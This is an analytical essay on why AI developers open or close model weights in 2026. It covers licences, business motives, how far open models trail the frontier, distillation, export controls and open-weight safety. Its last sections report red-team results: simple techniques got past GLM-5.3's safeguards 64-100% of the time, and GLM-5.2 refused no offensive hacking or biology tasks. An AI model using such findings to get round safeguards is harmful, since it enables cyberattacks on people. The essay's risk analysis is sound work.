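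### A licence that protects sales

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new licence, the Muse Model License, whose terms show which sales it wanted to keep. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers can adapt the model or put it in their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Meta also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

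Lambert described the revenue condition differently, as applying to companies with more than $20 million a month. The two thresholds differ twelvefold, and the two readings may also disagree on whether the condition covers companies that use the model without hosting it for others. On either reading, a large cloud provider has to negotiate with Meta before renting out the model, and Meta can ask for a share of the revenue or refuse.

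This middle course between open and closed gives the model free to small developers, who supply most of the ecosystem gain, while Meta keeps some control over the companies that could take the most sales from its interface. In the table of invented figures, the trailing firm with many customers lost $2.4 billion a year by opening its model. If a licence let it keep $2 billion of its original $3 billion, it would lose only $1 billion, less than the $1.5 billion it gains, so opening the model would be profitable while it was still on sale.

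Meta imposed no such condition on Muse Glimmer, which has the Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains tools for them, reports in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) that it added support for Glimmer to several widely used programs on the day of its release. Companies hope for this kind of outside help when they open a model, and Glimmer is too weak for anyone to earn much by hosting it. Meta therefore attached tighter terms to the model with more sales at stake. Concern about danger could explain the ban on military use, but not why Meta treats a host with $10 million in revenue differently from one with $30 million.

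### Rivals, size, investors and China

In July 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that releases might mainly help competitors and that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, two further reasons for caution. The first still has some force, because a published model reveals its design as well as its answers, and Zuckerberg values even a two-month lead. In the August letter he also defended distillation, writing that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe", though he was asking for American labs to be allowed to learn from other models, which is consistent with limiting what others can observe of Meta's. But protecting its methods from rivals matters more to Meta as it catches up, so this reason can't easily explain why Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed while still nine points behind.

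Model size is a poor explanation for which models Meta opened. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, though it uses only 42 billion of them to process each token, a small chunk of text. Riley reports that Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory in total. Meta opened this model but kept Muse Ember, a much cheaper one, closed.

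Investors are a likelier influence. In October 2025, Zuckerberg's warning of even heavier spending sent Meta's shares down sharply, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A paid model is an obvious answer to shareholders who ask what the spending will earn. But the new lab's leaders had discussed a closed flagship three months before the shares fell, so the drop can't have started the change, though it may have made the change harder to reverse. Investors could also push Meta toward open weights. Nolan thought Meta's August return to them was partly an attempt to reassure investors that the company could still compete with the frontier labs.

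Wanting an American alternative to Chinese models is clearly a reason to release open ones. In the August letter Zuckerberg wrote that open models would make up a large share of global AI use, and that the US and its allies should lead in them. Meta's interest in this is commercial as well as patriotic. He asked the government to loosen restrictions on training data and distillation so that American open models could compete, and looser rules on data would also help the closed models Meta sells. Nolan observed that the commitment to openness gave Meta a political argument for government support. A company with no recent open model of any size would find that argument hard to make.

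Chinese releases reduce both what Meta gains by publishing a model and what it could have earned by selling a weaker one. They already supply cheap models for Meta's apps and advertisers to build on, and they already put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, so Meta gains less by publishing another. Few customers will pay much for a weaker model when they can get a better one for free. Meta's remaining gain is among customers who want an American model. On JobBench, a test of agents, Meta measured 61.8 for Muse Spark Open, against 31.1 for Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Several Chinese models beat Muse Spark Open at coding. It would therefore have been hard to sell against Kimi K3, but it was a strong free option for anyone who wouldn't use Kimi K3. eWeek likewise saw the August pledge as a bet that wide distribution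 would attract developers and shape standards.

Meta's changes of policy make that bet harder. When Netscape opened part of its web browser in 1998, it first proposed a licence that let it use outsiders' improvements in a proprietary product. Lerner and Tirole report that only about two dozen outside developers' postings arrived in the first year. They attribute much of this to the code's tangled structure and some of it to suspicion of Netscape's commitment. Developers who built on Llama and then found no open successor for over a year have a similar reason to hesitate, so Meta may now get less from a release than it did in 2024.

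### Telling the explanations apart

The business explanation and the "open when behind" hypothesis each predict that Meta would open Llama, because Meta had no model sales to lose and was also trailing. Both also predict that a company that is ahead and sells access will keep its best model closed.

The two explanations make different predictions about a company that trails its rivals and has something to sell, which describes Meta for most of 2026. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, quotes Zuckerberg calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". That is good evidence that Meta had trailed, since it implies that none of the four Spark models Meta had closed before October was a frontier model. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unnamed Meta executive conceded in April that the first Muse Spark had gaps compared with rival products and called it "an early data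 point on our trajectory". The rivals version predicts that a company that describes itself this way will publish its weights, but the business explanation doesn't if the company wants to charge for the model.

Muse Ember is a clearer case, and the rivals version gets it wrong too. Muse Ember's selling point was its price, and anyone with the weights could have undercut Meta. In the August letter, Zuckerberg wrote that people want the most advanced models "or most advanced at a given cost". A company that can lead on cost has sales to protect even if its models trail on ability.

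The timing fits the business explanation less neatly. When Meta closed the first Muse Spark in April 2026, the model had no paid interface, only a private preview for selected partners, so that explanation has to rest on what Meta planned to sell. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) reports that after forming the new lab, Meta began to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Even if Meta was unsure it would have a business to protect, it had good reason to wait, because it could open Muse Spark later if sales disappointed but could not have undone an open release.

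Meta's promise on 10 August to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 is harder to explain by business reasons, because Meta was then selling that model as its best. A company protecting its sales would not normally tell customers that they could soon get the product free. The promise makes commercial sense if Meta planned to replace the model before publishing it, or if it already intended to restrict large hosts. Both are plausible, but nobody outside the company can show that Meta had decided on either by then.

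That difficulty is general, because outsiders can't observe ecosystem gains, harm to rivals or lost sales. With suitable guesses about all three, the inequality can be made to fit nearly any decision. It is more useful for predicting what Meta will do with Muse Spark 1.3. Now that Meta has fallen well behind again, both versions of the hypothesis would let it open that model. But 1.3 scores only a point above Ember, which Meta sells. Publishing 1.3 would let other companies offer something slightly better than Ember, although they would probably pay more to run it. If business reasons govern the decision, Meta will hold 1.3 back while Ember is selling, or release it with conditions on hosts at least as strict as those on Muse Spark Open. A release under Apache 2.0 would count heavily against the business explanation.

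## Do other developers also open only what trails the frontier, and can that supply last?

None of the companies that led the field in 2026 published the weights of its best model. Some trailing companies did, while others just as far behind did not. Among developers other than Meta, trailing therefore looks almost necessary for opening a flagship model, but it is a poor predictor of which trailing companies will do so.

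### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best open model about three months behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and the best American open model about six months behind. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. He measures lag in the usual way, counting the days from when the first closed model to score as high as each major open model went on the market to when the open model's weights were released.

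Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scores 337 on this index. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open model appeared in the following month, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368.

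The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so it depends on when it is measured. It also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot started selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, only 52 days behind Fable 5.1. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

He puts Llama 3.1 405B surprisingly close to the frontier, 71 days behind at release, while other measures put it between four and 16 months behind. By his estimate, Llama 3.1, which Meta opened in 2024, was about as far behind as the first Muse Spark, which Meta closed in 2026. A cutoff of around four months otherwise separates the Llama flagships from the Muse ones fairly well, but on his figure it would group Llama 3.1 with the Muse models.

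Most other estimates for 2026 are close to Raschka's. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on its index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from almost 10 months in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

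All these figures probably understate how far open models trail, because they rely mostly on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to 10 months on those with private data. Amazon's (2026) results for Ergo and its competitors show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every closed model in the comparison, including Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Fable scored 78.7. On Amazon's set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable scored 72.6. Amazon designed the private tests and its own model did better than Kimi on them, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. On those tests, Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and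 Claude Opus 4.8, but fell far behind the current one.

### What each developer opened and kept

The lags below for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the other figures in days come from Raschka.

| Developer | Opened | Kept closed | How far the open model trailed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | No flagship | 95 days, 64 days |
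| DeepSeek | R1, V4 Pro | No flagship | 130 days, about 2 months |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | No flagship | About 3 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Reflection | Beam | No flagship | Further than Muse Spark Open |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Large 4 | The first Mistral Large (2024) | Large 4 is further behind than Ergo |
| Amazon | Ergo | Its earlier Nova models | 175 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen3; promised Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen4-Max | Alibaba ranked Qwen3.8 second in the world |
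| Google | Gemma | Gemini | Behind Google's own Gemini |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok-1, Grok 2.5 | Newer Grok models | One or more generations for Grok 2.5 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Its GPT flagships | Behind OpenAI's own best |

OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI mostly behave as the own-best version predicts. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before it launched the closed GPT-5, much as Meta released its two October models three days apart. Google sells Gemini and gives away the smaller Gemma models. Elon Musk's xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4. Its earlier release doesn't fit as well, because xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024, 11 days before it announced Grok-1.5.

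OpenAI, Google and xAI have contributed little to the supply of near-frontier open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open releases from 2023 to August 2026. The list includes one model from OpenAI, gpt-oss, and none from Google or xAI. Every entry after gpt-oss is from Zhipu or Moonshot.

A ranking from July 2026 allows a rough test of both versions. *Kimi K3*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, ranks eight developers by their best model: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Zhipu, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Only Moonshot and Zhipu opened their best models. The rivals version implies that all seven developers behind Anthropic should have opened theirs, which is right for three of the eight, or four if OpenAI counts as level with Anthropic. The own-best version is right for six, but this is weak support, because a rule that no developer ever opens its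 best model would also be right for six.

The rivals version doesn't easily explain why some trailing companies stayed closed. Google was seventh, behind two Chinese companies that published weights, and it kept its best model private. Mistral launched its first Large model in 2024 as a closed product, although it trailed GPT-4. Amazon's Nova models were never near the frontier, and Amazon didn't publish their weights either. Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon trailed both before and after it changed its policy, so its rank can't have caused the change.

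### Has anyone opened a model from the front?

The clearest case of a leader opening its best model is still OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Moonshot has come closest since. Its Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when Moonshot published it on 27 July. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro then scored 55 in October, below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Willison adds that Moonshot's own benchmarks showed the model about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot promised the weights that day and published them 12 days later, as planned.

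Moonshot apparently thought it was level and opened its best model anyway. Its three-point gap is also a problem for defenders of the rivals version. To explain why Meta closed Muse Spark, they have to count Meta as level even though the model was five points behind. By that standard Moonshot was level too and should have closed K3.1 Pro. If they count Moonshot as behind, they have to count Meta as behind as well, and then they can't explain why it closed Muse Spark.

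Even so, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader, and nobody in 2026 opened its best model while leading on ability. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and Ergo at about 38 on version 5 of the index. Those scores aren't comparable with the earlier 55, but they put Moonshot ahead of Amazon.

Rank doesn't explain Alibaba's change of course either. Interconnects reports that Alibaba historically sold access to its largest models through its cloud business and published smaller ones. In July it previewed Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and promised to release its weights. Alibaba ranked the model behind only Fable 5 but hadn't shown any benchmarks (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*). In November it launched Qwen4-Max without open weights, which Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, called a departure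 from earlier Qwen flagships.

Alibaba made similar boasts both times. In November it said that Qwen4-Max beat Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, although its own charts were more mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, compared with 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Alibaba promised its weights when it thought it was second and withheld them when it was behind an open rival on at least one major test, which is nearly the opposite of what the rivals version predicts. It may simply have gone back to its old habit of selling its largest models.

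### Why some trailing companies open their best model

According to Interconnects, most Chinese labs want to build the best models they can, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. In its account, they published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from California, where few people would have paid an unknown Chinese company for access. This explanation partly links openness to a lab's rank, but through reputation and market access.

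A shortage of computing power strengthens the case for opening a model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its machines, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company that can't serve more customers loses few sales when others host its model. Krywko points out that opening K3 lets Moonshot spread it using other companies' hardware.

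Amazon has a different reason to release an open model, which is that it earns money when companies run Ergo on its cloud, whether or not it charges for the model. It has also optimised Ergo for the chips it designs. Amazon says that customers want to control their AI, run it on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Lambert also mentions American customers' worries about depending on Chinese models in the long term. Amazon can use an American open model to sell cloud services to those customers even if the model is three months behind Kimi.

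Moonshot is using its licences to try to get paid without closing its models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalls that under the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, large commercial products only had to display the model's name. With K3, companies can still use the model internally for free, but anyone who sells it as a service has to make a deal with Moonshot, as Interconnected explains. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a similar plan at Alibaba. Amazon also released Ergo on revenue-sharing terms, and Meta has its own version of these terms for Muse Spark Open.

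Lambert thinks a crucial question about open models is whether these agreements bring in money, because the answer will show whether companies like Amazon have a long-term commitment to them. If the agreements do bring in money, a company that catches up to the frontier could keep publishing its flagship, since it would lose less by doing so. If they don't, a company that needs revenue will probably do what Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

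### Reasons to expect another trailing developer

If the leaders keep their best models closed, near-frontier open models have to come from developers that trail them and can afford very large training runs. The number of such developers has been growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big Chinese companies in other parts of the tech industry have begun building language models, and compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing so from scratch. In the US, Reflection published Beam in October and Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling 2 Small in November. Amazon's Ergo surprised most people who follow the field, because the company had closed its AGI lab in July.

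Catching up is also cheaper than leading. Interconnects argues that American labs spend heavily on large, uncertain steps, while Chinese labs concentrate on reaching a level others have already shown to be possible. Chinese labs have raised far less money, yet Moonshot was ahead of Google and Meta in the July ranking. Moonshot also says that changes to its design and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient to scale than K2, so it gets more ability from each unit of computing.

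A ban in one country would probably not end the supply. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that training a strong model just short of the frontier costs little compared with running AI for large numbers of users. If the US banned open models above some amount of training computation, another state would eventually pay for one and release it, and Americans would use it with less oversight than before. Governments that don't want to depend on a few foreign companies have a reason to pay. Chinese politics also seemed to favor continued supply after July, when President Xi Jinping committed the country's AI industry to open source at a conference in Shanghai. Days earlier, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had reported that policy analysts expected Beijing might tighten its rules as Chinese models approached the frontier.

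Open-weight models don't lack demand. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. Lambert finds that Western models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even when the Western models come out later. A Western company that trails Moonshot therefore has a reason to release its weights, because it can win users without having the best benchmark scores.

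### Reasons to doubt it

The claim that there will always be another developer depends on a small number of companies. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, and only 23 of them were better than every earlier open model when they came out. In late 2026, Moonshot is the only developer whose open model is within about three months of the frontier, and Ergo, probably the next best, is three months further back. New developers add to the supply only if they can build a model as good as Moonshot's Kimi.

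Money may not be enough to build a better open model. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, responding to the suggestion that someone should spend a few billion dollars on a model better than Kimi and publish it. He said the shortage is of talent, because most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread over about a hundred start-ups. He thinks the staff at Moonshot, which develops Kimi, are as skilled as those at the American labs.

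Funding for open models is also uncertain. Interconnects forecast in mid-2026 that Chinese open labs would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effect three to nine months later. It is too early to check this forecast. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its new investors will presumably ask why it gives away models it could charge for.

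American open models have depended a good deal on Nvidia, which funds open developers and publishes its own Nemotron models. Nvidia gains when many companies run AI, because its biggest customers may design their own chips. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Lambert thought the funding would very likely end. By 2 December Lambert's podcast was calling it "Jensen's blip", and Nvidia had announced Nemotron 4 Super the day before. The immediate danger seems to have passed, but the supply is fragile, since one man's resignation made it look doubtful.

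Scarce chips also weaken the business case for open models, which should be cheap because hosts compete to serve them. Lambert observes that hosting companies can't get enough chips, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so many, so they hardly compete on price. He thinks closed labs will win in such a market, since they have greater scale and can fit their models to their own data centres. They may also pull further ahead in ability. Interconnects expects training to rely increasingly on feedback from people who use AI tools at work, and a company that publishes weights sees little of what other companies' customers do with its model. Trailing developers would then still exist and might still publish, but they would be further behind the frontier.

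OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, raised a different objection in July, arguing that open-weight models slow AI progress and that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". As Interconnects explains the economic part of his argument, strong open models cut the closed labs' profits and lower what investors will pay for their shares, leaving the labs less to spend on the next model. Interconnects accepts this but thinks the effect is too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic, and it welcomes the slower pace. If Ball is right, though, a large supply of open models would slow the frontier that their developers are following.

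### Chips, distillation and Europe

Chinese developers train some of their models on American chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely. A Kimi model released 64 days behind the frontier would be about 14 months behind after a year without a successor. Such delays could harm the supply of open models more than Moonshot's closing one flagship.

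American officials and labs also object to Chinese companies' distillation of American models. According to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling on an industrial scale. Anthropic published *Distillation defenses* in October, and OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November. Lambert lists both posts for his podcast. If the defences work, catching up will cost more, though how much more is uncertain. In Interconnects' view, distillation helps Chinese labs but won't decide whether they keep up, and K3 owes little to it.

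Washington has considered acting against Chinese open models. Axios, as quoted by Interconnects, reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Lambert still expects a major hack involving a popular Chinese open model at some point, and fears that lawmakers would respond with careless rules.

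In his August letter, Zuckerberg asked for looser rules on distillation and training data. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models because he thought restricting them would give Americans worse AI and concentrate power. He also wanted to keep export controls on chips, which he credited with slowing foreign labs, and opposed any policy that would delay American releases even by a month.

Two of these requests conflict. The best open models are Chinese, and the chip controls Zuckerberg supports are meant to make Chinese models worse. Americans benefit less from being free to download Kimi if Moonshot can't train its successor. Zuckerberg could reply, as he has written, that American open models should be the best, but so far he has published only models that trail Kimi.

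Zuckerberg's view of distillation is also convenient for a company in Meta's position. Trailing developers gain from learning from others' models, while leaders mostly lose, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the leaders' side. Zuckerberg defends distillation on principle, arguing that all AI learns from human knowledge. That principle would let Moonshot distil Claude as freely as Meta could, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to slow foreign labs. Ball's criticism is broader because he objects to open models themselves, but he made it before the letter appeared, and he works for a company that sells closed models.

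The EU's AI Act helps open developers less than its reputation suggests. It exempts developers of genuinely open-source general-purpose models from some of the duties in Article 53. As Constantin explains, the exemption doesn't apply to models that carry systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Any model near the frontier is likely to exceed that. Even below the threshold, a licence with revenue-sharing terms or a list of banned uses probably doesn't count as genuinely open source. The developer of a small model under a traditional open-source licence gets the exemption, while Moonshot and Meta have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. But because the exemption covers only part of one article, losing it probably wouldn't persuade anyone to close a model.

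### What happens when an open developer catches up

The two versions of the hypothesis lead to opposite forecasts. Suppose a developer trails the frontier by four months and replaces its flagship every three months, while the next-best open developer trails it by six months (these figures are invented). The table shows how far the best open model lags the frontier on the day its weights come out.

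| | While the developer trails by four months | After it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals version | 4 months, because it opens each flagship at once | 6 months, because it stops and the next developer becomes the best source |
| Own-best version | 6 months, because its own old models are 7 months behind when they come out | 3 months, because it opens each flagship when it replaces it |

Under the rivals version, a company that catches up stops releasing open models. People who rely on open models should then want the best open developer to keep improving but never catch up. The real numbers for Moonshot are close to the invented ones. If it had kept K3.1 Pro closed, Ergo would probably have been the best open model on 3 December, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. Before Ergo came out, the supply would have been even worse.

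Under the own-best version, catching up improves the supply, as long as the company goes on publishing its old models. Meta released Muse Spark Open, probably the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, 71 days after launching 1.2. A company that was level with the frontier and kept to that schedule would publish models a little over two months behind, which is about where Moonshot is now. But under the own-best version a company can also keep its old models closed, as OpenAI and Google have done with nearly all their superseded flagships since 2023. Anyone who expects a leading company to supply good open models therefore has to identify a business reason for it to do so, such as Amazon's chips.

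The forecast is less optimistic under the threshold explanation, because a fixed limit on danger doesn't depend on a developer's rank. A developer that trails by four months reaches the limit four months after the leader and then stops opening new flagships, whether or not it has caught up. If every developer applied the same limit, open models would stop becoming more capable within months of the leaders reaching it. In practice, some would set a higher limit or ignore it, and the best open model would then come from the developer with the loosest standard among those that could still afford to train one.

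## If open models are released only when they trail, what does their safety record show?

People who expect open release to stay safe usually argue from experience. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Past releases of open-weight models have caused limited harm.
2. Future releases will be like past ones in the ways that matter.
3. So future releases will cause limited harm.

The first premise held up well until at least the summer of 2026. People have misused open models, as when Chinese military researchers adapted an early Llama model, but nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to one. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, conceded this but warned that the absence of a known catastrophe "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That goes a little too far, because a clean record is evidence of safety. Its weight depends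 on how many releases could have gone badly and how closely the next one resembles them.

Few open releases could have gone badly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, and all but the 23 record-setters added little to what people could already download. If those 23 all carried the same independent risk of catastrophe and none occurred, the risk per release could still have been as high as 12%, because at that rate all 23 would avoid catastrophe about 5% of the time (0.88²³ ≈ 0.05).

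Hardly anyone thinks the risk of releasing a Llama model was near 12%. Testers had found the models too weak to do much damage, and that finding is more reassuring than the count. That reassurance doesn't extend to a model that testers find strong.

The "open when behind" hypothesis is relevant to the second premise. A new release can differ from earlier ones both in how capable the model is and in whether better models already exist when it comes out.

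| | Too weak to worry most safety testers | Strong enough to worry them |
|---|---|---|
| Trailed better models at release | The Llama models: years of use, limited harm | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: a few months of use |
| Led the field at release | GPT-2 in 2019: no strong evidence of misuse, according to OpenAI | No case |

If developers open only models that trail, the bottom right cell stays empty. The safety record is then evidence about releasing weaker models when others already have stronger ones. It is almost no evidence about releasing the strongest model, which Zuckerberg was offering to do in 2024 when he promised openness and predicted that Llama would lead the industry.

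### What a trailing release adds

The usual way to make this comparison is to estimate marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out how to do this. Analysts should name a particular threat, assess how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse. They should also consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research at the time had skipped the comparison, so it couldn't show whether open models were adding to the danger.

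What the safety record of open models shows depends on what was already available when each was released, and fewer comparable models are available near the frontier. Epoch AI scores models on a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. In October 2026 the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 and the best closed ones scored 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Publishing a model that scored 161 would add one point to what anyone can download, while publishing the best closed model would add 11. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, a rise of eight points, and Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict to selected defenders. An extra point doesn't always mean the same increase in danger, but opening the leading model would clearly be a different kind of act from opening one that trails.

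The fair baseline for most misuse is the best open model, because tests of safeguards suggest that criminals would struggle to get what they want from closed ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and chose the tests, so the comparison may favor its own models. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar finding from the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2, the previous open model from Zhipu, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it.

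The marginal test compares a new model with the best open model already available, and that baseline rises each time someone publishes a better one. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model one point stronger than the best open one. Each can truthfully report that its release added one point, so every release passes the test, but the public ends up with a model ten points stronger, and no developer has to justify the total increase. Analysts could avoid this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, but a developer that wants to publish has little reason to choose that comparison.

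Moonshot has turned a version of "open when behind" into a safety policy. When it unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Under that rule, a developer may release any model whose hacking ability another model already matches. If "absolute" includes closed models, as it seems to, Moonshot could have released a model 11 points better at hacking than any other open one without breaking its rule. The limit also rises whenever Anthropic or OpenAI launches a model that is better at hacking.

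Moonshot went further than its rule required. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. This approach is doubtful because finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding code. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) cites early benchmark data as evidence that K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, despite the curbs.

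### How much time a lag buys

Someone who favours open release can accept all of this and still find the hypothesis reassuring. If developers open only models that trail, the strongest model is never open, and society always gets a warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, named the interval before a capability spreads the "adaptation buffer". She argues that once a leading lab reaches some capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce, so trying to stop its spread for good will fail. Governments should use the buffer to make society harder to hurt.

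The size of the buffer can be estimated from the speed of the frontier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure models by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR, where they work, found that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If an open model is *L* months behind, its horizon is

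27 × 2^(−*L*/3.6) hours.

An open model six months behind would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours, roughly one working day for a skilled person. At three months behind, which is Raschka's estimate of the overall gap, the horizon would be about 15 hours. Tests with private questions indicate a gap of eight to 10 months, which would shorten it to four to six hours. These conversions are rough because METR didn't measure the lag itself and the lag varies with the kind of work, but a few months still makes a large difference when ability doubles this fast.

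But if the trend holds, the open model that is six months behind will reach 27 hours in about May 2027, and the one that is three months behind will get there in February. By May the closed models would be at about 86 hours, still a little over three times the horizon of the model six months behind. That lead helps if safety depends on defenders having better tools than attackers, but not if the danger begins at a fixed level. If a 27-hour horizon is enough to plan some kind of attack, everyone would have that ability half a year after the first lab does.

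### Open weights and the capability of April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is already one case to check. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the open models' lag in October. Adding six to seven months to 7 April would put the first open model of that strength between early October and early November.

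Zhipu launched the first candidate, GLM-5.3, in mid-August, and its weights were public by mid-September. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who argues for open models and has no reason to exaggerate their dangers, agreed that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures".

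The comparisons with Mythos 5 below come from Zhipu's launch figures, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports under the company's other name, Z.ai.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's cyber index | 160 | 165 (Mythos Preview, April) |
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5, June) |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on real flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
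| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

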